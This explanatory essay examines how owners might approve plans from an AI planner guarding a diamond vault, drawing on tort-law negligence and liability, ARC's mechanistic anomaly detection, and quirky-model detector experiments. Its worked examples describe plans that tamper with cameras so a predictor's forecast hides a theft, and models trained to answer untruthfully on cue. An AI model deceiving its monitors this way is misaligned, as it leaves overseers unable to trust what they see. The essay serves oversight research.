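The tests of awareness are better suited to the investigation after a theft. If the system had worked out the theft and favoured the plan anyway, its developers would have good reason to distrust it in other situations. If it had never made the inference, they might instead give it a longer forecast or more time to reason. The justices in Farmer's case noted that, besides assigning blame, society may want to discourage harm that nobody foresaw and compensate its victims. They added that tort law does this with objective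 tests, which do not depend on what the defendant was aware of.

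## Negligence as a standard for approving actions

Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm others cause them. Under its rules on negligence, someone can be liable for a danger they never thought of if a careful person would have thought of it. A negligence standard could therefore cover the late theft, which the criminal test of recklessness leaves out.

### The haystack and the chemist

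*Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, was about a badly built haystack. Menlove had put it near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that belonged to Vaughan. Hay can ferment and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned Menlove that his might. He said he "would chance it". He also made a chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The stack eventually caught fire, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

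Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since it was not his fault if he wasn't very clever. Chief Justice Tindal replied that people's judgement varies as much as the length of their feet, so this would be no rule at all. The jury had to ask whether Menlove had been as careful as a man of ordinary prudence. Lawyers call this an objective standard. Baron Alderson defined negligence more generally in *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856) as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not.

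Menlove had heard about the danger for five weeks, so he is not a very good example of someone who failed to foresee one. Tindal's other example is closer to the late theft. He imagined a chemist who damages a neighbour's property by leaving together ingredients that are "singly innocent" but can ignite in combination. Tindal thought the neighbour would undoubtedly have a claim, and he did not require the chemist to have realised what the mixture would do. By the same reasoning, a guard who knew about the bolts, the battery and the thieves would be negligent if he switched to the battery without putting the three together.

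This standard also requires only the reasoning a careful person would have done. It is easier to apply to the chemist, who had only a few ingredients to think about, than to the predictor, which may represent thousands of facts.

### Two claims about the same fire

Courts do not hold careless people liable for every consequence of their carelessness. In October 1951, the engineers of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large amount of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, asked for advice and restarted it after hearing that it was safe. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal landed on something floating in it, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships.

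The wharf's owners lost their claim in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales. The trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have expected the ship's operators to know that furnace oil could burn on water. An earlier English decision, *Polemis*, would have made them liable anyway. In that case, stevedores had carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, causing a spark that ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The charterers had to pay because the fire resulted directly from the carelessness, even though nobody could have anticipated the spark. The Privy Council rejected that rule and limited liability to damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

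The owners of the two ships also sued, and won in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). On different evidence, the trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council held that this was enough for liability, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing and saved valuable oil. A reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The judges contrasted this with *Bolton v. Stone*, in which a cricket ball injured a woman on a quiet road. Players had hit balls onto that road about six times in 28 years, and the House of Lords decided that a reasonable man could have ignored so small a risk.

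The wharf's owners probably had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen it, so should the manager who restarted the welding, and under the law at that time his carelessness would have defeated the owners' whole claim. A court's finding about foreseeability can therefore depend on what the parties want to prove, so it doesn't reliably show the vault's owner what careful checking could have discovered.

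The foreseeability limit would not excuse the late theft. A reasonable person must have been able to foresee that battery-powered bolts might lose power and let thieves in, but not that they would open at exactly 22:10. The harm must also come from one of the risks that made the act careless. If the guard's only mistake was to leave the battery where somebody might trip over it, he would not be liable for a theft. Sloven (2015) describes how the Iowa courts adopted this test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law.

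### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its ropes. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

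Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the company that owned the barge had been careless in leaving her unattended. He wrote that its duty depended on the probability that she would break away (P), the seriousness of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The company would be liable if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He decided only that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse. The company therefore had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

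Hand's P was the probability that the barge would break away, and he did not ask whether anyone could have foreseen the tanker's propeller. An attendant guards against many different accidents, so nobody has to predict which one will happen. The vault's owner can use the formula the same way, taking P as the chance that a plan leads to some harm the predictor never computed, even if nobody can say what the harm is.

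The *Restatement (Third)*, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, uses similar factors but specifies the *foreseeable* likelihood and severity of harm. According to Perry (2024), the predominant view is that the formula is meant to encourage efficient conduct, which means spending money on safety only when it prevents a larger expected loss.

Suppose the diamond is worth $10 million, and the owner can pay $50,000 for an extra check that would catch every uncomputed harm in a plan. In the earlier example of a million plans, 0.10% of the plans that passed the owner's rule were harmful, compared with 4.8% of those on the planner's shortlist.

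- **At 0.10%**, the expected loss is about $10,000. The check costs more than that, so it is not due.
- **At 4.8%**, the expected loss is about $481,000, more than nine times the cost of the check, so it is due.

The check is required once the chance of harm exceeds 0.5%, which is $50,000 divided by $10 million. Only the way of choosing the plan differs between the two cases. An owner who measured the harm rate on randomly chosen plans would get 0.10%, and would wrongly skip the check if they applied that figure to a top-ranked plan.

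A real check would probably miss some harms. If it catches a fraction c of them, the negligence standard requires the check when B < c × P × L, where B is the burden of checking, P is the probability of harm without the check, and L is the size of the loss.

| Share of uncomputed harms caught | Expected loss avoided at 0.10% | Expected loss avoided at 4.8% | Is a $50,000 check due at 4.8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
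| 100% | $10,000 | $481,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $5,000 | $241,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $2,000 | $96,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $1,000 | $48,000 | **No** |

A plan that passes such a check may still be dangerous. If the check catches half of the 50 harmful plans on the shortlist and rejects no harmless ones, 25 of the remaining 1,014 plans are harmful, or about 2.5%. If each further check costs $50,000 and catches half of the harmful plans that earlier checks missed, the second avoids an expected loss of about $123,000, the third about $62,000, and the fourth only about $31,000. Under the formula, the owner should therefore run three checks, which leaves a 0.63% chance of losing the diamond. But if all three checks miss the same harmful plans, the second and third are a waste of money and the risk stays at 2.5%.

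The burden of a check can include the harm it causes as well as its price. Perry points out that a precaution can harm other people, and that courts have shown little interest in this. For example, news platforms that withhold unconfirmed details about alleged swindlers are less likely to defame an innocent person, but the swindlers may find more victims. In the vault, a check might leave the owner with no defence against robbers for the hour it takes.

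But reasonable care does require keeping the bolts on the mains, even at a 0.10% risk, because the electricity costs only a few dollars and the expected loss is $10,000. The same reasoning applies to the oil in Sydney Harbour, where the risk was small but would have cost almost nothing to avoid.

### Strict liability

For some activities, a person has to pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The rule in the *Restatement (Third)*, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, applies if an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not "one of common usage". Blasting is a typical example. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook includes, a court adopted an earlier version of the rule in a claim over damage to a family's property.

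The risk must be foreseeable, but the particular accident need not be. In one of Lewis & Clark's teaching examples, a farmer burns straw on his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, 10% of such fires spread to neighbouring land, and his spreads when the wind unexpectedly picks up. If burning straw is uncommon enough to meet the second condition, he can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted the wind.

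In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues for treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that current US law falls short partly because it requires provable negligence. To prove negligence after a late theft, the victim would have to show that a careful developer would have found the harm, which could be very hard if nobody understood the plan. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the system caused the loss.

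Either condition could exclude the vault from strict liability, however. If reasonable care requires a $50,000 check that catches every uncomputed harm, then reasonable care removes the risk and the activity is no longer abnormally dangerous. Strict liability is therefore most relevant when no affordable check works well. And if AI planners become common, they may fail the second condition no matter how dangerous they are. Shavell (2024) calls that condition a serious policy mistake because it excludes every common dangerous activity.

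Strict liability does not tell the owner which plans to reject, but it makes the developer pay for every loss. The developer therefore has a good reason to buy the check when the expected loss is $481,000, and no reason to when it is $10,000. The developer would take the same precautions as under the Hand formula, but would also pay for the thefts that reasonable care doesn't prevent, and so may use the system less often.

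Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main policy problem.

### Whose care the standard measures

In the vault, a court could examine the care taken by the AI system, the people who developed it or the owner who approved the plan. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should focus on the people. Many legal rules depend on intention, which current AI programs do not have as humans do, so applying them to programs might leave nobody liable. Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for judging people by their actual state of mind is to protect their liberty.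 For example, people might stop criticising public figures if every honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. A program has no such liberty to protect, so where a person would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use the program.

One of their examples is a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would treat the model as a product with a defective design and ask whether its designers had chosen the training data carefully, tested for risks and installed filters. They would not compare it to a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story. After a late theft, a court using this approach would ask whether the developers should have built and tested a system that works out when batteries run out. The court would not have to decide whether the predictor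 itself was careless.

Ayres and Balkin also hold users responsible. They say that people who prompt a language model should take reasonable steps to verify its output, at least while invented answers remain common, and that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care a person owes. If a human guard with the same information as the predictor would have been negligent, the owner couldn't avoid responsibility by giving the guard's job to the predictor. The owner here risks only their own diamond, but the barge company in Hand's case was also looking after its own property, and its carelessness still reduced what it could recover from others.

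In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to attribute intention to AI. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. These factors would help when a system pursues a harmful goal over many steps, but they seem less useful for the late theft, which the system is not pursuing at all.

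Another proposal is to judge the system by its record. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a standard from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. A court could apply this standard without knowing the system's internal state. But if the weights reflect how much of the work each group does, the standard will become easier to meet as AI systems do more of it. Suppose human guards lose a diamond on 1% of nights, AI systems lose one on 5% on average, and one particular system loses one on 4%. If humans guard half the vaults, the average is 3% and the system is unreasonable. If humans guard only a tenth, the average is 4.6% and the system is reasonable, although it still loses diamonds four times as often as a human guard.

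In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws. If those laws include the duty of reasonable care, such an agent would presumably have to look for harmful consequences itself before acting.

Most of the other proposals concern developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests holding them to the standard of professionals, and is sceptical of companies that confidently predict their products' benefits but say the harms are impossible to predict. According to *Operational Agency*, a company's internal safety reports can be evidence that it could foresee a harm. A developer who offers only the limited guarantee has arguably put in writing that the reporter may miss other harms. The developer would then find it difficult to claim that nobody could have foreseen a harm of this kind, even if nobody foresaw the battery.

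Developers couldn't necessarily defend themselves by saying that their competitors don't check for such harms either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a higher standard for AI agents built for a particular field, such as guarding vaults, but warns that this might discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialised agents.

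The proposal most relevant to ELK is the "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (2026). It would require developers to build in safeguards, including points where the system must verify that it is respecting the user's constraints. Because such controls are costly and imperfect, the standard requires proportionate checks when high risk is foreseeable, and explicitly does not require a perfect translation of the model's internal state. A developer could therefore meet the standard without solving ELK. Switching the bolts to a battery while thieves are in the building seems to warrant a check, but the developer would have to anticipate that kind of situation when designing the system.

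Legislation has not settled the question. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, though *Catastrophic Liability* still uses the draft's definition of a duty of care as a guide. In the United States, Gervais and Nay apply their framework to recent wrongful death claims against the provider of an AI chatbot. It may sometimes be hard to find a person to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal persons such as corporations have always acted through people who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law, but that AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. A rule that somebody must approve each plan would at least provide an identifiable person.

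### Where the formula is hard to apply

The owner can't calculate P for a harm that nobody has worked out, but to decide on the $50,000 check, they only need to know whether P is above 0.5%. If the chance of harm is the same every night, about 600 nights in a row without a loss would give them 95% confidence that it is lower. The record would have to come from plans that the same planner had ranked at the top, because randomly chosen plans would make the system look safer than it is. The owner would have to restart the count after any significant change to the planner. The record would also omit any harm that nobody had noticed yet.

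The formula is also hard to use when the loss is much larger than the value of a diamond. If L is $10 billion, the formula requires the same check at a risk of one in 200,000, and no realistic number of trial nights could show that the risk is lower. If L has no upper limit, the formula requires every precaution that helps at all, whatever it costs, and gives the owner no way to choose between them.

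Compensation also has limits, because a developer can't pay for a loss larger than everything it owns, and money can't bring back the dead. Weil's current framework, as summarised in a talk notice (Harvard College, 2026), includes punitive damages for uninsurable risks and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability after the event alone cannot deal with catastrophic risk.

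It is also unclear whom to compare the predictor with. A careful person watching the same footage would not have noticed the battery, so by that standard the predictor was not careless. But a careful person with all the predictor's facts would probably have foreseen the theft if somebody had pointed out the three relevant ones. In *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the Privy Council asked what a competent chief engineer would have realised, but forecasting pixels is not an established profession that could provide a similar standard.

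The owner could invent one, such as a competent engineer with access to everything the predictor represents, but would still have to decide how long this engineer may spend on the plan. An engineer given only the three facts that matter would need no more than a minute. With 1,000 facts and no hint about which ones matter, an engineer who spent one second on each set of three would need more than five years to check them all.

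## Flagging a plan by how its prediction came about

An engineer with access to everything the predictor represents would still have to work out what it means for the diamond, which could take years. In its 2022 follow-up to the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a test that skips this step. The owner checks whether the forecast shows a diamond for the same reason as on earlier nights when the diamond really was safe, and distrusts the plan if the reason is different.

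This test has no component that answers questions, so it doesn't require training a direct translator instead of a human simulator. It also doesn't require the predictor to have a concept of theft.

### The steps of the test

1. Choose a function f that takes in a night's footage and plan and gives a number describing the forecast. For example, f(x) could be the percentage chance, according to the predictor, that the diamond will appear on its pedestal for the whole hour.
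2. Collect a trusted dataset D of nights when the diamond appeared to be safe only because it was. Suppose f averages 90 on these nights.
3. Find an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce such high values on D.
4. Take a new plan, x\*, with f(x\*) = 99, and ask how much of the 9-point difference comes from the mechanisms in that explanation.
5. Flag the plan if they leave too much of the difference unexplained.

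The forecasts need explaining because a picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, stable over time and consistent from several angles. ARC wants an explanation of how the calculation works, rather than the explanation that training made the predictor match reality, because the weights alone determine what the predictor does. In a predictor that simulates physics, for example, the picture might be stable because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes.

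Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing. A stormy night may be unlike anything in D, but the diamond can still appear on camera for the usual reason.

### Several reasons for the same picture

A real predictor would probably have many mechanisms that lead it to forecast a diamond, and some tampering may have got into D despite the owner's care. ARC therefore proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of D that could involve tampering. It calls a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the diamond's appearances on D. For a new plan, the method uses whichever plausibly good set explains the forecast least well.

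Suppose ε is 0.1% and the predictor has four mechanisms, with these invented shares:

| Why the forecast shows a diamond | Share of D | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | Result for a new plan that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Passes |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.91% | No | Passes |
| A new kind of lock traps the thief | 0.04% | Yes | Flag |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Yes | Flag |

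Together, the top two mechanisms explain 99.91% of D, which is enough without the others. The method therefore flags camera tampering, but also the new lock, because both are rare. ARC considers this a serious problem, since the owner wanted an AI system partly to invent new defences.

A possible remedy is to add a pressure plate under the diamond and ask why the plate and the camera agree. When the new lock works, they agree because both detect the same diamond, whereas after tampering they agree because a thief has faked both readings. Whether the method could use this difference depends on the form the explanations take, so ARC left the idea for later.

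### The camera case and the late theft case

In the camera case, the usual explanation is that light from a stable object in the room reaches the lens. Once the thief puts up his photograph, the light comes from that instead, so the explanation fails and the method flags the plan. ARC argues that the method would flag even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances don't rearrange it, whereas a swap is a large disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

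The method can flag the plan even if nothing in the predictor represents "stolen". It would flag command 17, which freezes the camera, because diamonds don't usually appear in forecasts as a result of a repeated frame.

In the late theft case, the camera works and the diamond is on its pedestal until 22:00. The thieves stay downstairs for the whole hour, so the forecast shows a diamond for the most common reason in D, which is that nobody tries to steal it. The method therefore flags nothing. The theft at 22:10 does not affect how the forecast arises, so even a perfect explanation of the forecast would leave out the theft.

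The battery might still trigger a flag if the explanation were detailed enough. The diamond stays where it is partly because the bolts are shut, and from 21:50 a battery keeps them shut. If the mains kept them shut on every night in D, the method might treat the battery as a new reason. But then it would also flag a battery that lasts a week, and if enough nights in D had used good batteries, it would flag neither battery, so a useful warning would be luck. The pressure plate would probably remove the warning, because the plate and the camera agree due to a real diamond being there.

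Mechanistic anomaly detection can therefore catch a harm the predictor never inferred only if the harm, or whatever hides it, changes how the predictor reaches its forecast. These are mostly harms that a planner can exploit through the forecast, so the test is strong where searching for plans is most dangerous. But the chilled vault would probably pass the test, because the predictor wrongly expects the bolts to hold and forecasts a diamond in the usual way.

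### What the method needs

The test needs a formal definition of an explanation. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complicated predictor's weights make diamonds stay in place, so it is looking for something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument. This is a reasoned estimate that people can revise when someone points out a missed consideration. The approach starts by presuming that quantities are independent, then adds reasons why they are not.

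Suppose the camera shows the diamond on 99% of nights and the plate registers its weight on 99%. If the two were independent, both would detect it on 98.01% of nights, but both actually detect it on 99%. The argument that one diamond causes both readings explains the extra 0.99 percentage points. If a thief fakes both readings on a new night, that argument doesn't apply.

Somebody also has to find the explanations, and ARC said in 2022 that there was a good chance this would prove impossible. One reason for doubt, raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC researcher, is that a search for explanations has limited capacity. It would have to use some of that capacity to explain any scheming by the model, which doesn't affect performance in training, without wasting capacity on everything else that doesn't affect it. The vault's predictor has a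 similar problem when it is trained on pixels alone.

Finally, the trusted dataset has to be clean and varied. If it contains no attempted robberies, the method may flag every successful defence. The owner can be most sure about easy nights, when people understand everything that happened. But the new plans will be harder to understand, and they may differ from those nights in many harmless ways.

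### Where ARC's programme stands

In late 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its research time on defining heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, another post in the former researcher's series, explains that ARC wanted a practical test of whether it had explained a model well enough. It chose anomaly detection and low probability estimation (estimating how often a model does something very rare). The researcher left after a little more than a year and writes in the series introduction that they became sceptical of the whole agenda.

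The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed direction in 2025. Its *Competing with sampling* presents the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The usual way to find out how often a network gives some output is to run it on many random inputs and count. A talk titled *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle" as the conjecture that an algorithm that works from the network's structure can always do at least as well.

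This gives "explanation" a measurable meaning, because a good explanation should produce accurate estimates for a given amount of computation. It is also easier to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

ARC has since proved a result for one simple kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied basic layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm never runs an input through the network. It tracks averages, covariances and more complicated statistics of the activity in each layer, and works out how the next layer changes them. If n is the width of the network and δ the size of the error, the running times grow as follows:

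- sampling: n² / δ²
- the best version of their algorithm: n / δ²

For small enough errors, the algorithm's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. In tests on networks of width 256 with a more common activation function, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

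The algorithm is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to sample 5,695 inputs, it had a relative error of under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Sampling that many inputs would usually find no such event.

A method like this could eventually help developers train models to avoid disasters that never happened in training. But the vault's predictor is a trained network, and Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random ones. They think explaining a trained network will probably require access to its training history. They also leave open how to handle real-world inputs that no formula describes, such as camera footage.

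According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the current plan is to monitor training, detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve the estimates.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes explanations would help developers define training objectives by the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind the diamond test. ARC has done little on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the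 main bottleneck.

ARC has largely put the method aside for now but has not refuted it. Even if it worked completely, the method would not cover the late theft.

### Experiments with quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tried simpler detectors on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For example, the faulty rule for addition accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, as in 34 + 21 = 65.

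The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to give the right answers to Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard questions. The best method recovered 75% of the difference in performance between Bob's untruthful answers and Alice's correct ones, so the models often represented the truth even when they output something else.

For anomaly detection, they collected the probe outputs from every layer into a list of numbers, x, for each question. Using only Alice's easy questions, they calculated the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how the numbers vary together. They scored each new question by its distance from that average:

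distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

When the output is a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations it is from the average. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an output of 4 has a distance of (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4.

The measure of success was the chance that one of Bob's hard questions, picked at random, gets a higher score than one of Alice's. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The averages ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most sets of questions. It was weaker on capitals, science questions and authors, where the models' behavior differed less between Alice and Bob.

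However, every trusted question contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting when it was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for each character. They tested many kinds of detector on two models, using names that had not appeared in the trusted data. For one standard detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every set of questions except modular addition.

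The averages across detectors varied widely:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to treat the two groups of names differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
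| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

Some of the scores are low because Llama had not learned the unusual behaviour, so there was little to detect. But Llama had learned it for city populations and reviews, and the detectors' average performance on those tasks was still no better than chance, or barely better. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. Combining detectors may not help much, since most of those that read the models' activity directly made nearly the same distinctions.

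The detectors did about as well when the correct answer matched the faulty rule's answer as when the two differed. Mechanistic anomaly detection should do this, because the model may be reaching the right answer for the wrong reason. But a detector that had only learned to recognise the type of name would produce the same result.

These detectors measure how unusual the model's internal activity is, without using an explanation, so their failures do not show that ARC's proposal would fail, and their successes provide only limited support for it. In every experiment, the cue was also meant to change how the model reached its answer, as the photograph does in the camera case. A closer test of the late theft case would use a model that answers correctly and in its normal way but leaves out a harm that follows from the same facts.

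## Working out consequences before approval

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not flag the late theft plan because the predictor produces its forecast in the usual way. To catch the theft, a person or a program has to add 20 minutes to 21:50 and notice who is waiting downstairs. Several methods can do this before the owner approves the plan, but each has limits.

### Longer forecasts and deferred judgement

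The simplest change is to run the forecast until 23:00. The predictor then has to work out the theft to get the later frames right, and the planner drops the plan.

But the planner will now treat 23:00 as it used to treat 22:00, and may save power by charging the battery for 75 minutes instead of 20. If it does, the bolts will open at 23:05, five minutes after the new forecast ends.

Developers can also train the predictor to forecast more things, such as the charge in each battery or whether the diamond is in the room at 08:00. The diamond's presence is a particularly good target because one answer covers many kinds of theft. But somebody has to record the right answers for training, and the list of things to forecast will leave some out. For example, if the thieves only copy a key tonight and return next month, the diamond will still be there at 08:00.

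Long forecasts are also harder to learn. A year of footage contains 8,760 separate hours but only 52 separate weeks, so the predictor trains on far fewer examples of how a week turns out.

Christiano and colleagues accept a short horizon on purpose in their rough plan for using ELK, which leaves judgements beyond the next 24 hours to later delegates. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner considers the people they could delegate to, such as themselves tomorrow if the AI locks the door and themselves tomorrow if it doesn't.
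2. They ask what happens to each of these people over the day, and pick the one they prefer.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick next, and so on down a long chain.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

All of this happens before anyone acts, so a theft on the tenth day can count against today's plan, but only if the AI foresees it.

Harms already in motion are also a problem for the plan. Christiano and colleagues recognise that a later delegate may end up in a bad situation and wish the AI had acted differently earlier. They want the AI to take this into account now, but say that doing so adds significant complications, and leave the details open. If the AI doesn't take it into account, the plan depends on each day's owner being able to repair any damage from the day before. Tomorrow's owner can recharge a battery that still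 has ten hours left, but not one that ran out during the night.

Some harms also damage the judgement of the people who are supposed to notice them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slight change in the air that causes people no immediate problem but slowly impairs their judgement. They suggest keeping people, where possible, in conditions like those they are adapted to, which doesn't require anyone to work out what the new air would do. In the vault, this would mean leaving the bolts on the mains unless there is a good reason to change them.

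They have another idea for delayed harms that somebody has planned. Suppose a marketer picks a ten-second advert so cleverly that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer is happy with this, so asking them reveals nothing wrong. But nearly all the versions of the viewer who saw other adverts would dislike the result. Going by the majority would protect the viewer even if nobody understood how the advert worked. This relies on such outcomes being rare unless someone selects for them, which isn't true of flat batteries. Going by the majority doesn't help if most of the plans that look good at 22:00 use a nearly empty battery.

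### A separate search for harms

The owner could instead leave the forecast as it is and add a program that looks for harms in what the predictor represents:

1. The owner lists the harms to look for, such as theft, fire and flood.
2. An honest reporter supplies the facts that the predictor represents about the plan.
3. The program combines these facts and checks whether any combination leads to a harm on the list.
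4. It stops when it has used up a set budget, then reports what it found and how much it checked.

The reporter only has to be honest about computed conclusions here, so the limited guarantee is enough for its part of the work. The program draws the rest. With the three facts in the late theft case, it has seven combinations to check:

| Facts combined | What follows |
|---|---|
| The bolts switch to the battery at 21:50 | The bolts now depend on a battery |
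| The battery lasts 20 minutes | Nothing about the diamond |
| Thieves are waiting below | Somebody wants to get in |
| The switch and the battery life | The bolts open at 22:10 |
| The switch and the thieves | A theft is possible if the battery fails, at an unknown time |
| The battery life and the thieves | Nothing more |
| All three | **A theft at 22:10** |

A real predictor would represent many more facts. With n facts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three. Suppose the program can check a million combinations a second:

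| Facts | Pairs | Sets of three | Time to check every set of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Almost none |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 0.16 seconds |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 2.8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 | 46 hours |

With 1,000 facts, the search is practical for a single plan. It would take more than five years for a million plans, but only about two days for the 1,039 on the planner's shortlist in the earlier example. Harms that depend on four facts take much longer to search for, because 1,000 facts form about 41 billion sets of four, and checking them all would take 11.5 hours for each plan.

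The program can save work by building on what it has already found. It first checks the pairs, and learns from the switch and the battery life that the bolts open at 22:10. It adds this to its facts, and then needs only one more pair to reach the theft. If 1% of the 499,500 pairs give a conclusion worth keeping, the two rounds take about 18 million checks instead of 166 million. However, the program will miss a harm if none of the pairs that lead to it gives a conclusion worth keeping. For example, three chemicals may be harmless in every pair but explode when all three are mixed.

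The program can also work backwards from a harm. For the diamond to be stolen, somebody has to be near it and something has to let them in. So the program only has to check who is near, what keeps them out, what keeps the bolts shut and how long the battery lasts, however many other facts the predictor represents. A competent engineer would probably find the late theft this way, but the method depends on having the harm on the list and identifying the right causes.

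False alarms may limit the search before computing time does. If the program wrongly flags one in a million sets of three facts as harmful, it will raise about 166 false alarms for every plan with 1,000 facts, and each will need a second, more careful check.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Unlike the search program, an AI system trained through debate has a reason to look for harms. Two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In the recursive version, one side breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check.

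In the vault example, one system might claim that the diamond is safe all night because the walls, door and bolts will hold. The other challenges the bolts. The first replies that a battery powers them, and the second asks how long it lasts. The judge could not have followed the whole plan, but now only has to do one addition.

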